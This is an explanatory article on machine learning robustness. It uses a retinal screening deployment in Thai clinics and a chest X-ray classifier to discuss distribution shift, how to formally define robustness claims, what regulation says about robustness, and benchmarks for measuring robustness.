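# Machine learning robustness: how to define it, find what undermines it, and improve it through data

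## What happens when a trained model meets new data

Machine learning robustness is the capacity of a trained model to keep performing well when its data change. A machine learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to examples, such as photographs of eyes paired with a doctor's diagnosis, rather than one that a person wrote by hand. Developers test the model on examples they kept out of the fitting, and the scores are often excellent. Performance in use is often worse, because cameras, patients and working habits differ from place to place. Robustness researchers study how much worse it gets, why, and what developers can do about it. The vocabulary is still unsettled. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) searched the indexes of three standard textbooks for the word "robustness" and found it in none.

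### A retinal screening system in Thailand

One well-documented case is a system that Google took to clinics in Thailand to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors find it late. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Before the system arrived, nurses sent photographs of patients' retinas to specialists elsewhere, and an answer could take ten weeks.

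The system looked ready when it was tested on stored photographs. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, ran it on images from 7,517 patients across all 13 Thai health regions. They compared it with the ophthalmologists, trained nurses and technicians who grade such images for the national programme. The system flagged 97% of the images that showed disease serious enough to need a referral (its sensitivity), while the graders flagged 74%. It correctly passed 96% of the remaining images (its specificity), while the graders passed 98%. The test was fairly demanding because the training images came from other populations, which Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, identifies as patients in the United States and India.

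Two details of the 2019 test make the result seem less certain. The specialists who set the reference grades mostly re-examined images on which the system and the grader disagreed. When the researchers adjusted for this, the system's estimated sensitivity fell to 0.86 and the graders' to 0.61. The researchers also excluded 4,595 of 29,943 images, about 15%, because the system or the grader had marked them as ungradable. They acknowledge that this exclusion may have inflated the system's performance.

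A working clinic cannot leave those images out, because each one belongs to a patient waiting for an answer. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at eleven clinics. The fieldwork took eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images (*MIT Technology Review*, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections added delays, with each image taking 60 to 90 seconds to upload (Engadget, *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*).

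The system gave the rejected images no grade, which is a different failure from giving a wrong one. Okolo attributes the rejections to training on high-quality images. But the developers had also deliberately set a quality threshold to protect accuracy, and a strict threshold would produce rejections even in a model trained on plenty of dim photographs. Some of the pictures may also have been too poor for anybody to grade. The 2019 test provides some support for this explanation. Specialists reviewed a sample of about 1,000 images that the system and the regional grader disagreed on whether it was possible to grade, and they agreed with the system 71% of the time. Figures from American clinics also suggest that the photography contributed. MDedge, a medical news service, reported that 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics,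 where a trained ophthalmic photographer took the pictures.

Beede's team changed the protocol during the study so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images before anyone sent the patient on a second trip. A prospective trial at nine Thai primary care sites later gave better evidence of accuracy. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients and found an accuracy of 94.7% for vision-threatening disease, compared with 93.5% for the retina specialists who read the same images. The difference could be due to chance. Google has since said that its retinopathy model has supported more than 600,000 screenings. A system can therefore stay accurate in the field and still leave many patients without a result, so whether it counts as robust depends on whether one is judging its accuracy or its ability to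 give patients a result.

### What a held-out test measures

Developers built the Thai system with supervised learning, which fits a rule f that takes an input x and predicts a label y. Here x is a retinal photograph of 779 by 779 pixels and y is a grade of disease severity. The rule is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers so that the predictions better match the known grades.

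The *training distribution*, p(x, y), is the population of inputs and labels from which the developers draw their training data. A loss function L sets the penalty for each prediction, for example 0 for a correct grade and 1 for a wrong one. What the developers would like to make small is the *risk*, the expected loss over the whole population:

R(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], for (x, y) drawn from p

They cannot compute it, because they have only n examples. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is the practice of choosing the model with the lowest average loss on those examples instead:

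R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

A low R̂ proves little by itself, since a rule that memorised all n photographs would score zero. Developers therefore split their data at random into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, choose its settings on the validation set, and use the test set only at the end. The average loss on the test set estimates R(f), provided that the test examples are independent of one another and of the training examples, and come from the same distribution. This condition is called the *i.i.d. assumption* (independent and identically distributed).

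When the assumption holds and a model grades 95% of 1,000 independent test images correctly, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so the developers know quite precisely how it will do on further images from p. The calculation gives them no information about images from any other distribution q, where the risk could be the same or far higher. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) therefore treats good i.i.d. performance as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It uses the engineers' term "train-serving skew" for models that do well in development but badly in deployment.

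Both halves of the assumption can fail without anyone noticing. The Thai archive held about four photographs per patient. If developers split such an archive at random by photograph, images of the same retina would appear in both the training and test sets, and the test score would be too high. The other half fails when the whole collection is unrepresentative, and testing doesn't reveal this because the test set has the same defect as the training set. Freiesleben and Grote point out that formally testing whether two distributions of images match would require vast data sets, so in practice people defend the assumption with domain knowledge.

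A test score is also an average, so a model can score well even if it does badly on a small set of patients. This matters once the mix of patients changes.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution and the data that the model meets in use. One can factor the joint distribution in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

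Here p(x) is the distribution of photographs, and p(y) describes how common each grade is. p(y|x) is the probability of a grade given the photograph, and p(x|y) is the distribution of photographs of eyes with a given grade. The kinds of shift differ in which of these terms changes.

In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. The cameras in the Thai programme ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*. A clinic that replaces its camera will therefore produce unfamiliar pictures, but any given picture still deserves the same grade as before. Dim light has a similar effect until the photograph is so dark that the lesions disappear. No rule can then recover the grade from the pixels, and more training will not help.

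*Label shift* is a change in p(y) with p(x|y) fixed. For example, a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same. In the 2019 data, 31.7% of the images from health region 1 showed referable disease, against 6.0% in region 3. If the model is equally accurate in both regions, with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.96, about 92% of the images it flags in region 1 are truly diseased (0.317 × 0.97, divided by that same product plus 0.683 × 0.04), but only about 61% in region 3. The rest are false alarms.

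*Concept shift* is a change in p(y|x), which can happen while p(x) stays the same. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues note that the threshold for referral may depend on a programme's resources. If a clinic starts referring mild disease as well as moderate disease, the correct label for a photograph of mild disease changes from "no referral" to "referral", and a model that learned the old rule will mislabel it.

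The last kind, *subpopulation shift*, concerns the mix of groups. Write g for a group, so that p(x, y) is the sum over all groups of p(g) · p(x, y|g). The shares p(g) change while the distribution inside each group does not, and as a result any of p(x), p(y), p(y|x) and p(x|y) may move for the clinic as a whole. The Thai system has a plausible weak group: among the most advanced cases, those that it missed were mainly eyes with inactive scar tissue or with scars from earlier laser treatment. Imagine an error rate of 30% on such eyes and 1% on all others. If the weak group makes up 2% of patients, the overall error is about 1.6%. If a nearby hospital starts sending its treated patients to the clinic and the share rises to 20%, the error becomes 6.8%, with no change in the model or in any single group. (The 2022 trial excluded patients with earlier laser treatment, so its accuracy figure has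 no bearing on this.)

Real changes rarely fit a single type of shift, and authors use the names inconsistently. Freiesleben and Grote illustrate label shift with covid-19, where dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs in 2020 but less prevalent in the variants of 2022. By the definitions above, this is a change in p(x|y), or how the disease presents. It belongs with concept shift because the same symptoms now point less strongly to covid-19. It seems safer to state which term changes than to rely on the name.

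### Natural, adversarial and model-induced change

The source of a change is separate from its mathematical form. *Natural shift* occurs without anyone targeting the model, such as when the light is poor, the clinic buys a new camera, or the population ages. The distribution q may be unfamiliar, but it does not depend on f.

In *adversarial change*, someone chooses an alteration because it makes the model fail. In the standard setting, the attacker searches for a small change δ to an input x, no larger than some limit ε, that maximises the loss L(f(x + δ), y). Freiesleben and Grote describe medical images in which added noise, invisible to a person, led a model to classify moles as malignant tumours with high confidence. Good results under natural shift are weak evidence of safety against such attacks, because a natural cause such as bad light in a clinic spoils only some photographs, while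 an attacker searches for the worst case.

*Model-induced shift* happens when using a model changes the data it receives. Freiesleben and Grote, drawing on work by Perdomo and colleagues on "performative prediction", give the example of a model that estimates the default risk of loan applicants. Its predictions were fair at first, but after some months better-off applicants had learned to game it, and poorer groups ended up with higher interest rates. Here q depends on f, as it does under attack, but nobody has to intend the model to fail. There were small signs of this in Thailand, where nurses retook or edited photographs that the system had rejected, and so changed the images it received. The usual remedy is to retrain on the new data, but the retrained model then changes people's behaviour again. Stable points, where performance is high and the predictions cause no further shift, exist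 only under very demanding conditions.

### Shortcuts and the causes of failure

A *spurious correlation* is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but fails in some setting that matters. Freiesleben and Grote cite a pneumonia model whose performance depended partly on hooks visible at the edges of the X-rays, which have nothing to do with the condition of the lungs.

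A *shortcut* is a decision rule that passes the i.i.d. test by using a feature other than the intended one. Diagnosing pneumonia from the hooks is a shortcut. Testing on held-out X-rays from the same collection will not expose it, because the hooks predict pneumonia there too.

When a model fails on new data, Ben Braiek and Khomh consider three possible causes. The first is *data bias*, a systematic difference between the training data and the population or task the model is meant for. The second is *model complexity*, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit chance patterns in its training set along with the real pattern. The third is *underspecification*, where the pipeline (the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model) can return many models that score equally on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

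All three can look alike in the clinic, as a good test score followed by poor results, but they need different fixes. Adding dim photographs to the training set is a sensible response to data bias, but it may do little about a pipeline that returns a different model each time it runs. Data bias is the natural first guess for the Thai system, given where the training images came from and how clean they were. Observation and interviews cannot show whether that guess is right. Testing it would require retraining the model with dim photographs added, retraining it again with nothing changed except the seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and comparing the resulting models on photographs from the clinics.

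## How to state a robustness claim

People who disagree about whether the Thai screening system was robust may have different measures in mind. Freiesleben and Grote propose a four-part definition of robustness, and anyone who fills in all four parts has to say which measure they mean.

### The parts of the definition

The *target* is whatever should stay stable, and the *modifier* is whatever varies. The *domain* limits which variations count, and the *tolerance* sets how far the target may move. In symbols, T is robust to M on domain D, with tolerance α, if

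d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

Here T is the target, such as a classifier's sensitivity. M is the modifier, such as the model of scanner that took the image, and m is one particular scanner model. T alone is the sensitivity under the original conditions, and T | do(M = m) is the sensitivity after switching the scanner to m. The function d measures the distance between the two, and α is a non-negative number.

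The do( ) notation, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means setting M to m from outside rather than observing cases where M was already m. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 92% at a hospital with one scanner and 85% at a hospital with another. The scanner may be responsible, but the second hospital may also see patients earlier in their illness, when the signs are fainter. Isolating the scanner's effect would require putting comparable patients through both machines, for instance by assigning patients to scanners at random. The definition doesn't require anyone to carry out the change, only that the target would stay stable if they did.

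The words "for every m" make the definition strict, because a single bad scanner makes the claim false, however rare it is. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which estimates how far a result might vary and weights each scenario by its probability. An improbable disaster barely changes such an estimate, but it refutes a robustness claim if it lies inside the domain.

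Almost anything in the pipeline can be the target or the modifier, as long as the modifier comes before the target. For example, one can ask whether a model's accuracy is robust to the choice of training algorithm, or whether an explanation of a prediction is robust to small changes in the image.

Ben Braiek and Khomh narrow the definition for deployed models. They call such a model robust if variations in its input data, within a specified domain of potential changes, do not degrade its predictive performance below the permitted tolerance level. In this definition, the target is always predictive performance and the modifier is always the input data.

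The narrower version also counts only losses. Under the general formula, if d is the absolute difference, a scanner that raised sensitivity from 92% to 97% would violate a tolerance of 3 points even though performance improved. Developers who prefer the general formula can avoid this by setting d to zero whenever performance improves. The narrower version is still ambiguous, because "below the permitted tolerance level" could refer to the largest acceptable loss or to the lowest acceptable score. A model can meet one of these limits and fail the other, as the examples below show, so a claim should give both numbers.

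### A claim for a chest X-ray classifier

Take a classifier that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from one scanner, which will be the reference, and they want to sell it to hospitals that use four other models. Their claim might read:

> On adult chest X-rays from scanner models A, B, C and D, the classifier's sensitivity for pneumonia at 90% specificity is at most 3 percentage points lower than on the reference scanner.

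A real claim would use the manufacturers' model names instead of letters. The target is sensitivity at 90% specificity, the modifier is the scanner model, the domain is the set {A, B, C, D}, and the tolerance is 3 points.

Fixing the specificity prevents developers from hiding a loss of sensitivity. The classifier flags an image if its score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold on scanner C would catch more pneumonia there but also flag more healthy patients, so specificity would fall below the 90% required on every scanner. Meeting that requirement means setting the threshold separately for each scanner, which takes labelled images that a small hospital may not have. If the developers keep one threshold everywhere, specificity can vary between scanners too, and the claim then needs a tolerance for each measure.

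Suppose the sensitivity is 92% on the reference scanner and 91%, 90%, 93% and 88% on the other four. The claim is false because scanner D loses 4 points, even though the average loss is only 1.5. The developers could improve the model, or remove D from the claim and tell hospitals so.

It is fairly easy to see what each part contributes by deleting it:

- **No target.** "Performance falls by at most 3 points on these four scanners" lets the developers pick the measure after seeing the results. If 5% of the images show pneumonia and sensitivity drops from 92% to 72% while specificity holds, overall accuracy falls by just one point (0.05 × 20).
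- **No modifier.** "Sensitivity falls by at most 3 points" doesn't tell a tester what to change. If the model fails on bedridden patients, whom staff X-ray with portable machines, the developers can reply that they never had those patients in mind.
- **No domain.** "Robust to a change of scanner" covers every scanner that anyone will ever build, so no number of successful tests can establish it. The developers can also dismiss any scanner that fails as too unusual to count.
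- **No tolerance.** Without the 3 points, the seller can describe the 4-point loss on scanner D as stable and the buyer can describe it as a failure, and they will be looking at the same figures.

The reference condition is easier to forget because it appears in the formula only as the bare T. Developers who chose a poor scanner as their reference could meet almost any tolerance.

In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan tie the domain to the changes reasonably expected in context, and the tolerance to the cost of errors. With a tolerance of 3 points, a hospital that sees 1,000 pneumonia patients a year would accept up to 30 more missed cases a year. The hospital is probably better placed than the developers to judge whether that is tolerable. The domain is harder to choose because nobody can list every future change. Ben Braiek and Khomh note that researchers usually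 test models on artificial distortions as a proxy for unforeseen shifts. This is reasonable for comparing models, but a claim based on such tests covers only the distortions tested. Showing that it extends to real scanners would take separate tests.

Researchers outside philosophy have arrived at much the same list. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) is a scheme from two American national laboratories for describing how far users can trust an AI system. It requires a performance indicator, a tolerance for changes in that indicator, and specific changes to the data, model or application. Other recent definitions are looser. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) describes robustness as maintaining "reliable predictive performance under specified changes" in the input data, but gives no tolerance beyond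 the word "reliable".

### Why stability needs a performance floor

A claim can have all four parts and still be worthless. A program that answers "no pneumonia" to every X-ray has a sensitivity of 0% on the reference scanner and on the other four, so the distance is zero and the program meets any tolerance. Fixing the specificity at 90% doesn't help, because a program that flags 10% of images at random has a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity of 10% on every scanner.

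Robustness can be undesirable for other targets too. Saliency maps are pictures that highlight the pixels most important to a prediction. Freiesleben and Grote cite work in which these maps proved robust to the specifics of the model, which is a problem because a map that looks the same whichever model made the prediction can hardly explain that model.

Freiesleben and Grote consider an analysis of robustness meaningful only once a model performs well enough under training conditions. But their formula doesn't include this requirement, so a developer can satisfy the formula while ignoring the requirement. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) includes the requirement in its definition, under which a learning scheme is robust only if its in-distribution error and its "out-of-distribution extension error" are both small.

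For the X-ray classifier, adding the clause "and its sensitivity on the reference scanner is at least 88%" would be enough. Together with the tolerance, this guarantees a sensitivity of at least 85% on each of the four scanners.

### Is this more than out-of-distribution generalisation?

Once the claim includes the floor, the purpose of the tolerance is less obvious. Suppose model P has a sensitivity of 95% on the reference scanner and 91% on each of the other four, while model Q has 89% and 88%. Q satisfies the whole claim, but P violates the tolerance because its sensitivity drops by 4 points. Yet P detects more pneumonia on every scanner, so a hospital choosing between them should presumably buy P.

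This is a good argument for dropping the comparison with the reference and talking only about *out-of-distribution generalisation*, which means performing well on data from a distribution other than the training distribution. A patient scanned on D benefits from a correct diagnosis and gains nothing from the model doing equally well on other scanners. The developers could promise a sensitivity of at least 88% on A, B, C and D, which is as testable as the original promise.

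Some work on robust learning already takes this view. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) evaluates methods by their generalisation error in the target environment, meaning the excess loss under the shifted distribution. Its bounds show that a stronger robustness setting reduces the model's sensitivity to the shift, which helps in the new environment, but enforcing it also adds error. Stability is therefore a means to good performance, and too much of it can make performance worse.

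Freiesleben and Grote give three reasons for keeping robustness as a separate concept. They argue that out-of-distribution generalisation has no agreed success conditions, because the term doesn't specify which distribution the model should generalise to, how large a drop is acceptable, or whether the model must also do well in-distribution. Ben Braiek and Khomh repeat this objection. It is a fair criticism of how people use the term, but it doesn't seem to show a fundamental problem with the concept. "Robustness" was just as vague until somebody listed its parts, and the promise of 88% on four scanners has clear success conditions.

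Their point about scope is harder to answer. Generalisation concerns predictive performance, whereas robustness can have any target. By altering a model's behaviour in regions where there are no data, someone can make LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining a model's predictions, give any explanation they want. The explanation changes, but the model's performance on real data need not, so no statement about generalisation would capture the problem.

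They also argue that robustness is a causal notion and so can guide improvements. If the developers know that switching to scanner D lowers sensitivity, they know what to work on, but a low score at the hospital that owns scanner D could have several explanations. This seems right, though a researcher could run the same controlled comparison and describe the result in terms of generalisation.

For claims about a deployed model's performance, the disagreement is mostly about words once the developers have named the distributions and the floor. It matters in practice when someone has to rank models like P and Q, and that ranking should use the absolute scores. The 4-point loss is still worth reporting because it shows that P depends on something about the reference scanner and might lose more on a fifth scanner.

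### A limit on what a claim can promise

For single predictions, a tolerance of zero means that a model that reads an image as a 2 must also read every nearly identical image as a 2. Hornischer (2026) proved in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that no useful classifier can meet this standard everywhere, given some assumptions that look harmless.

His simplest case is a model that classifies handwritten digits. Each image is a list of pixel values, so we can measure the distance between two images. Two images are relevantly similar if the distance between them is less than a fixed radius ε, say 0.1. The model *robustly* classifies an image as a 2 if it also classifies every relevantly similar image as a 2. Ideally, whenever the model classifies a realistic image as a 2, it does so robustly.

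We can gradually change the pixels of an image that the model classifies as a 2 until they match those of an image it classifies as a 3, using steps shorter than ε. If the images are a distance of 10 apart and the path is straight, 101 steps are enough. If the model met the standard, it would classify the first image as a 2 robustly, so it would have to classify the next image as a 2 as well, and so on up to the final image. But it classifies the final image as a 3. The label must therefore change somewhere along the path, where an image that the model classifies as a 2 is within ε of one that it doesn't.

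The argument does not depend on how the model was trained, so it applies to a perfect classifier as much as to a bad one. A classifier can meet the standard only by giving every image the same answer on whether it is a 2, which again makes it the constant predictor.

The proof assumes that the radius is the same for every image, that the standard applies to every realistic image, and that the realistic images are *path-connected*, meaning that any one of them can be changed gradually into any other without passing through an unrealistic image. The third assumption is the most doubtful for digits. Hornischer grants it only "some intuitive plausibility", and people may not write shapes halfway between a 2 and a 3. If the 2s and the 3s formed separate clusters more than ε apart, a model could be robust on both. The assumption seems more plausible for chest X-rays, because an infection can grow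 gradually from nothing.

Hornischer's main theorem drops path-connectedness and any particular definition of similarity. It starts from four principles instead:

- *Factivity*: a model that robustly shows a behaviour does show it.
- *Robustness*: trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- *Countermodels*: if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is some input where it is robustly absent. A model that can be trusted to recognise 7s should robustly refuse to call a completely black image a 7.
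- *Moore-closure*: if a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the model's resistance to being tricked into it by a tiny change.

Together they imply that if a trustworthy behaviour appears on any of an input's close neighbours, it appears on all of them, which rules out a decision boundary. The proof adapts Fitch's paradox, an argument from epistemology that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

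Hornischer's *non-uniform* version avoids this problem by letting the radius vary. Each image needs some radius within which the label is constant, but that radius can shrink as the image gets closer to the boundary. The argument that walks from 2 to 3 then fails, because its steps eventually become longer than the radius. This version gives up the Countermodels principle. The model is open to trickery only on images exactly at the boundary, and every such image has non-boundary images arbitrarily close to it, so the failure is never robust.

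The larger drawback is that almost any classifier meets the standard. A typical neural network's output varies continuously with the pixels. If it reports a stop sign whenever its output exceeds 0.9, then any image that scores above 0.9 has a small neighbourhood of images that also score above 0.9, and the classifier counts as robust in recognising stop signs however it was trained. The neighbourhood's radius may be smaller than a computer can represent. Requiring a minimum radius would bring the original problem back.

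The *probabilistic* version samples similar images, with closer images more likely to be chosen. It requires only that the label stays the same with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.7. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly allows a small proportion of altered images to be misclassified, and reports that this eases the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

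The probabilistic version gives up the worst-case guarantee, which matters a great deal if an attacker is looking for the exceptions. It also gives up Factivity, because most of an image's neighbours may be 2s when the image itself is not. Hornischer's example of a non-trivial behaviour under this version also violates Countermodels. He adds that combining such claims can fail. Two behaviours that each hold on 80% of similar images both exceed the threshold of 0.7, but they may hold together on only 60%. He considers the probabilistic version a promising start that needs more work.

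The theorem does not contradict the X-ray claim. It applies when the target is a single label, the modifier is the image and the tolerance is zero. The X-ray claim is about sensitivity, a proportion measured over many patients, so a few borderline images can get different labels on different scanners without changing sensitivity by 3 points. Developers who want to promise something about individual predictions should state what share of them may change.

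### Wording in standards and law

Official definitions are much less specific. ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard for AI terminology, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes a similar definition from another ISO/IEC document, with "a variety of circumstances" in place of "any circumstances". It also gives "generalizability" as another name for robustness, which conflicts with Freiesleben and Grote's view. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) points out that the framework is voluntary.

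The European Union's AI Act is binding. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), Article 15 requires providers to design high-risk systems that achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle and are as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

| Part of a claim | ISO/IEC 22989 | NIST framework | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
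| Target | "Level of performance", no measure named | The same | Accuracy and consistent performance; the provider declares the accuracy metrics |
| Modifier | Circumstances | Circumstances | Errors, faults and inconsistencies; feedback loops; attacks |
| Domain | Any circumstances | A variety of circumstances | The system's lifecycle, with no list of conditions |
| Tolerance | None given | None given | "As resilient as possible" |
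| Performance floor | None given | None in the definition | An "appropriate level" of accuracy, with no figure |

Read literally, the ISO/IEC wording describes a property no model can have. Freiesleben and Grote argue that universal domains make little sense, because every model's performance drops on some distributions. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show roughly that no learning method is best on every possible problem. The NIST wording avoids this problem, but a developer could claim to meet it with any system that has passed two different tests.

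Article 15 comes closest to a full claim. It is fairly concrete about one kind of model-induced shift: if a system keeps learning after release, providers must take measures against feedback loops that could bias its outputs. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, give some guidance on the word "appropriate". According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), the level of robustness should suit the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. This doesn't settle whether a loss of 4 points on scanner D is lawful. *Lost in Vagueness* finds this generality coherent for a law that covers every kind of AI system, but concludes that detailed standards have to supplement it. The gap matters to providers because fines for breaching their obligations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

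Article 10 of the Act also requires the training, validation and test data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. Providers must identify gaps in the data, examine it for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and take measures against those biases. As far as the purpose requires, the data must also take account of the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. In effect, this last duty requires providers to define a domain. Developers who intend to sell to hospitals with scanners A to D would struggle to meet it with images from the reference scanner alone.

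Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the requirements for these systems, including Articles 10 and 15, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains. The regulation was signed on 8 July 2026 and published on 24 July, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. It took effect on 27 July, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. For systems with uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also gives developers more room to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias,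 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The X-ray classifier would normally fall under the 2028 date because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. But its obligations may shrink before then. The 2024 text of the Act lists medical-device law in Section A of Annex I, and the Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for products under that section if the sector's own rules protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects, so the developers may not know until then whether Articles 10 and 15 will apply to them in full.

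## How to measure robustness

To test a robustness claim, developers have to choose the shifts, the score and the number of examples they need, and build a test set for each shift. They should do all of this before they see any results, and then compare the results with the tolerance they stated. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat the claim as a contract that a *stress test* can show the model has broken. A stress test is an evaluation designed to check a required behaviour that the i.i.d. evaluation does not cover.

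### Choosing the shifts and building the test sets

The robustness claim for the X-ray classifier covers scanner models A to D, so the developers need to test the classifier on X-rays from each of them. Researchers who compare general-purpose models have no such list and mostly use public benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks are based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

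*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's standard test images at five levels of severity each. The corruptions include Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression. This gives 75 altered copies of the test set, which keep their original labels because the corruptions don't change what object an image shows. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the same corruptions, since the benchmark is meant to measure performance on unfamiliar ones.

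ImageNetV2 contains new photographs instead of altered ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that the dataset's makers followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could. The resulting test set has 10,000 images, sampled a decade after the first, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024). Models were significantly less accurate on it than on the original, but their ranking hardly changed. The makers attribute the drop to slightly harder images, not to years of tuning models to the old test set. People are about equally accurate on both sets, so whatever makes the new images harder seems to affect models but not humans.

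*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects distribution shifts from real applications. Its Camelyon17 dataset tests whether a model can find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data. In iWildCam, the model must recognise animals photographed by cameras in new places, and in FMoW it must classify satellite images from later years.

Altered images are much easier to produce than new ones, but they may be a poor guide to how a model handles new ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They call a shift *natural* if the test images are unmodified and *synthetic* if someone has altered existing images to test robustness. Robustness to synthetic shifts was at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones. *Are We Making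 Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites WILDS for a similar finding, that large gaps persist on natural shifts even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks.

A test set can give misleading results even if it tests the right shift. Wrong labels lower every model's score, so Taori and colleagues used only natural test sets whose labels people had reviewed. ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects, shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, so they compared accuracy on those classes alone. Filtering can also distort scores. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one network, ResNet-50, got wrong. Because of this filter, models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while accuracy rises steeply among models better than ResNet-50.

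A benchmark that averages over many shifts gives extra weight to any kind of shift it includes several times. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines two corruptions as overlapping if networks' robustness to one correlates with their robustness to the other. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, each network's scores on the three are within six points of one another, so noise probably counts for more than it should in the average.

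Large models make it harder to know whether a test involves a distribution shift. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that designers of older test sets could choose an image style missing from ImageNet. Training sets gathered from the web may already contain that style. If a model has trained on many sketches, its accuracy on sketches is an in-distribution result.

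### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test. In a *stratified* test, developers split the standard test set by some feature and compare the model's scores on the resulting groups. For example, they could compute the X-ray classifier's sensitivity separately for bedridden patients and for everyone else. This needs no new images, but someone must have recorded which patients were bedridden, and there must be enough of them.

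In a *shifted* test, the developers draw a new test set from a different distribution and compute the average score on it. The new set could be X-rays from scanner D or ImageNet-C. Some reporting standards for medical AI require such a test.

In a *contrastive* test, developers alter individual inputs in ways that should not affect the answer and check whether each prediction changes. For the pneumonia model that relied partly on hooks at the edge of the X-rays, they could erase the hooks from each image and count the diagnoses that change. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, for such tests. In one of its sequences, a photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time over about 30 frames. The *flip probability* is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes. These changes may not show up in average accuracy. If altering 1,000 inputs turns 50 correct answers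 into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into correct ones, accuracy stays the same although 100 predictions have changed.

### Accuracy drop, accuracy ratio and effective robustness

A model f has accuracy acc₁(f) on the original test set and acc₂(f) on the shifted one. The *accuracy drop* is acc₁(f) − acc₂(f), and the *accuracy ratio* is acc₂(f) / acc₁(f). A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76% has a drop of 14 percentage points and a ratio of 0.84.

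It is hard to tell from these numbers whether 14 points is a lot, because the shift may be one that hurts every model. Taori and colleagues therefore compare a model with others of the same original accuracy. They took 78 standard models that had received no robustness treatment and fitted a function β, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of original accuracy. *Effective robustness* is the difference between the actual and the expected figure:

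ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here β is a fitted curve, not a multiplier. Taori and colleagues obtain it by converting both accuracies to logits, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and fitting a straight line to the results. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

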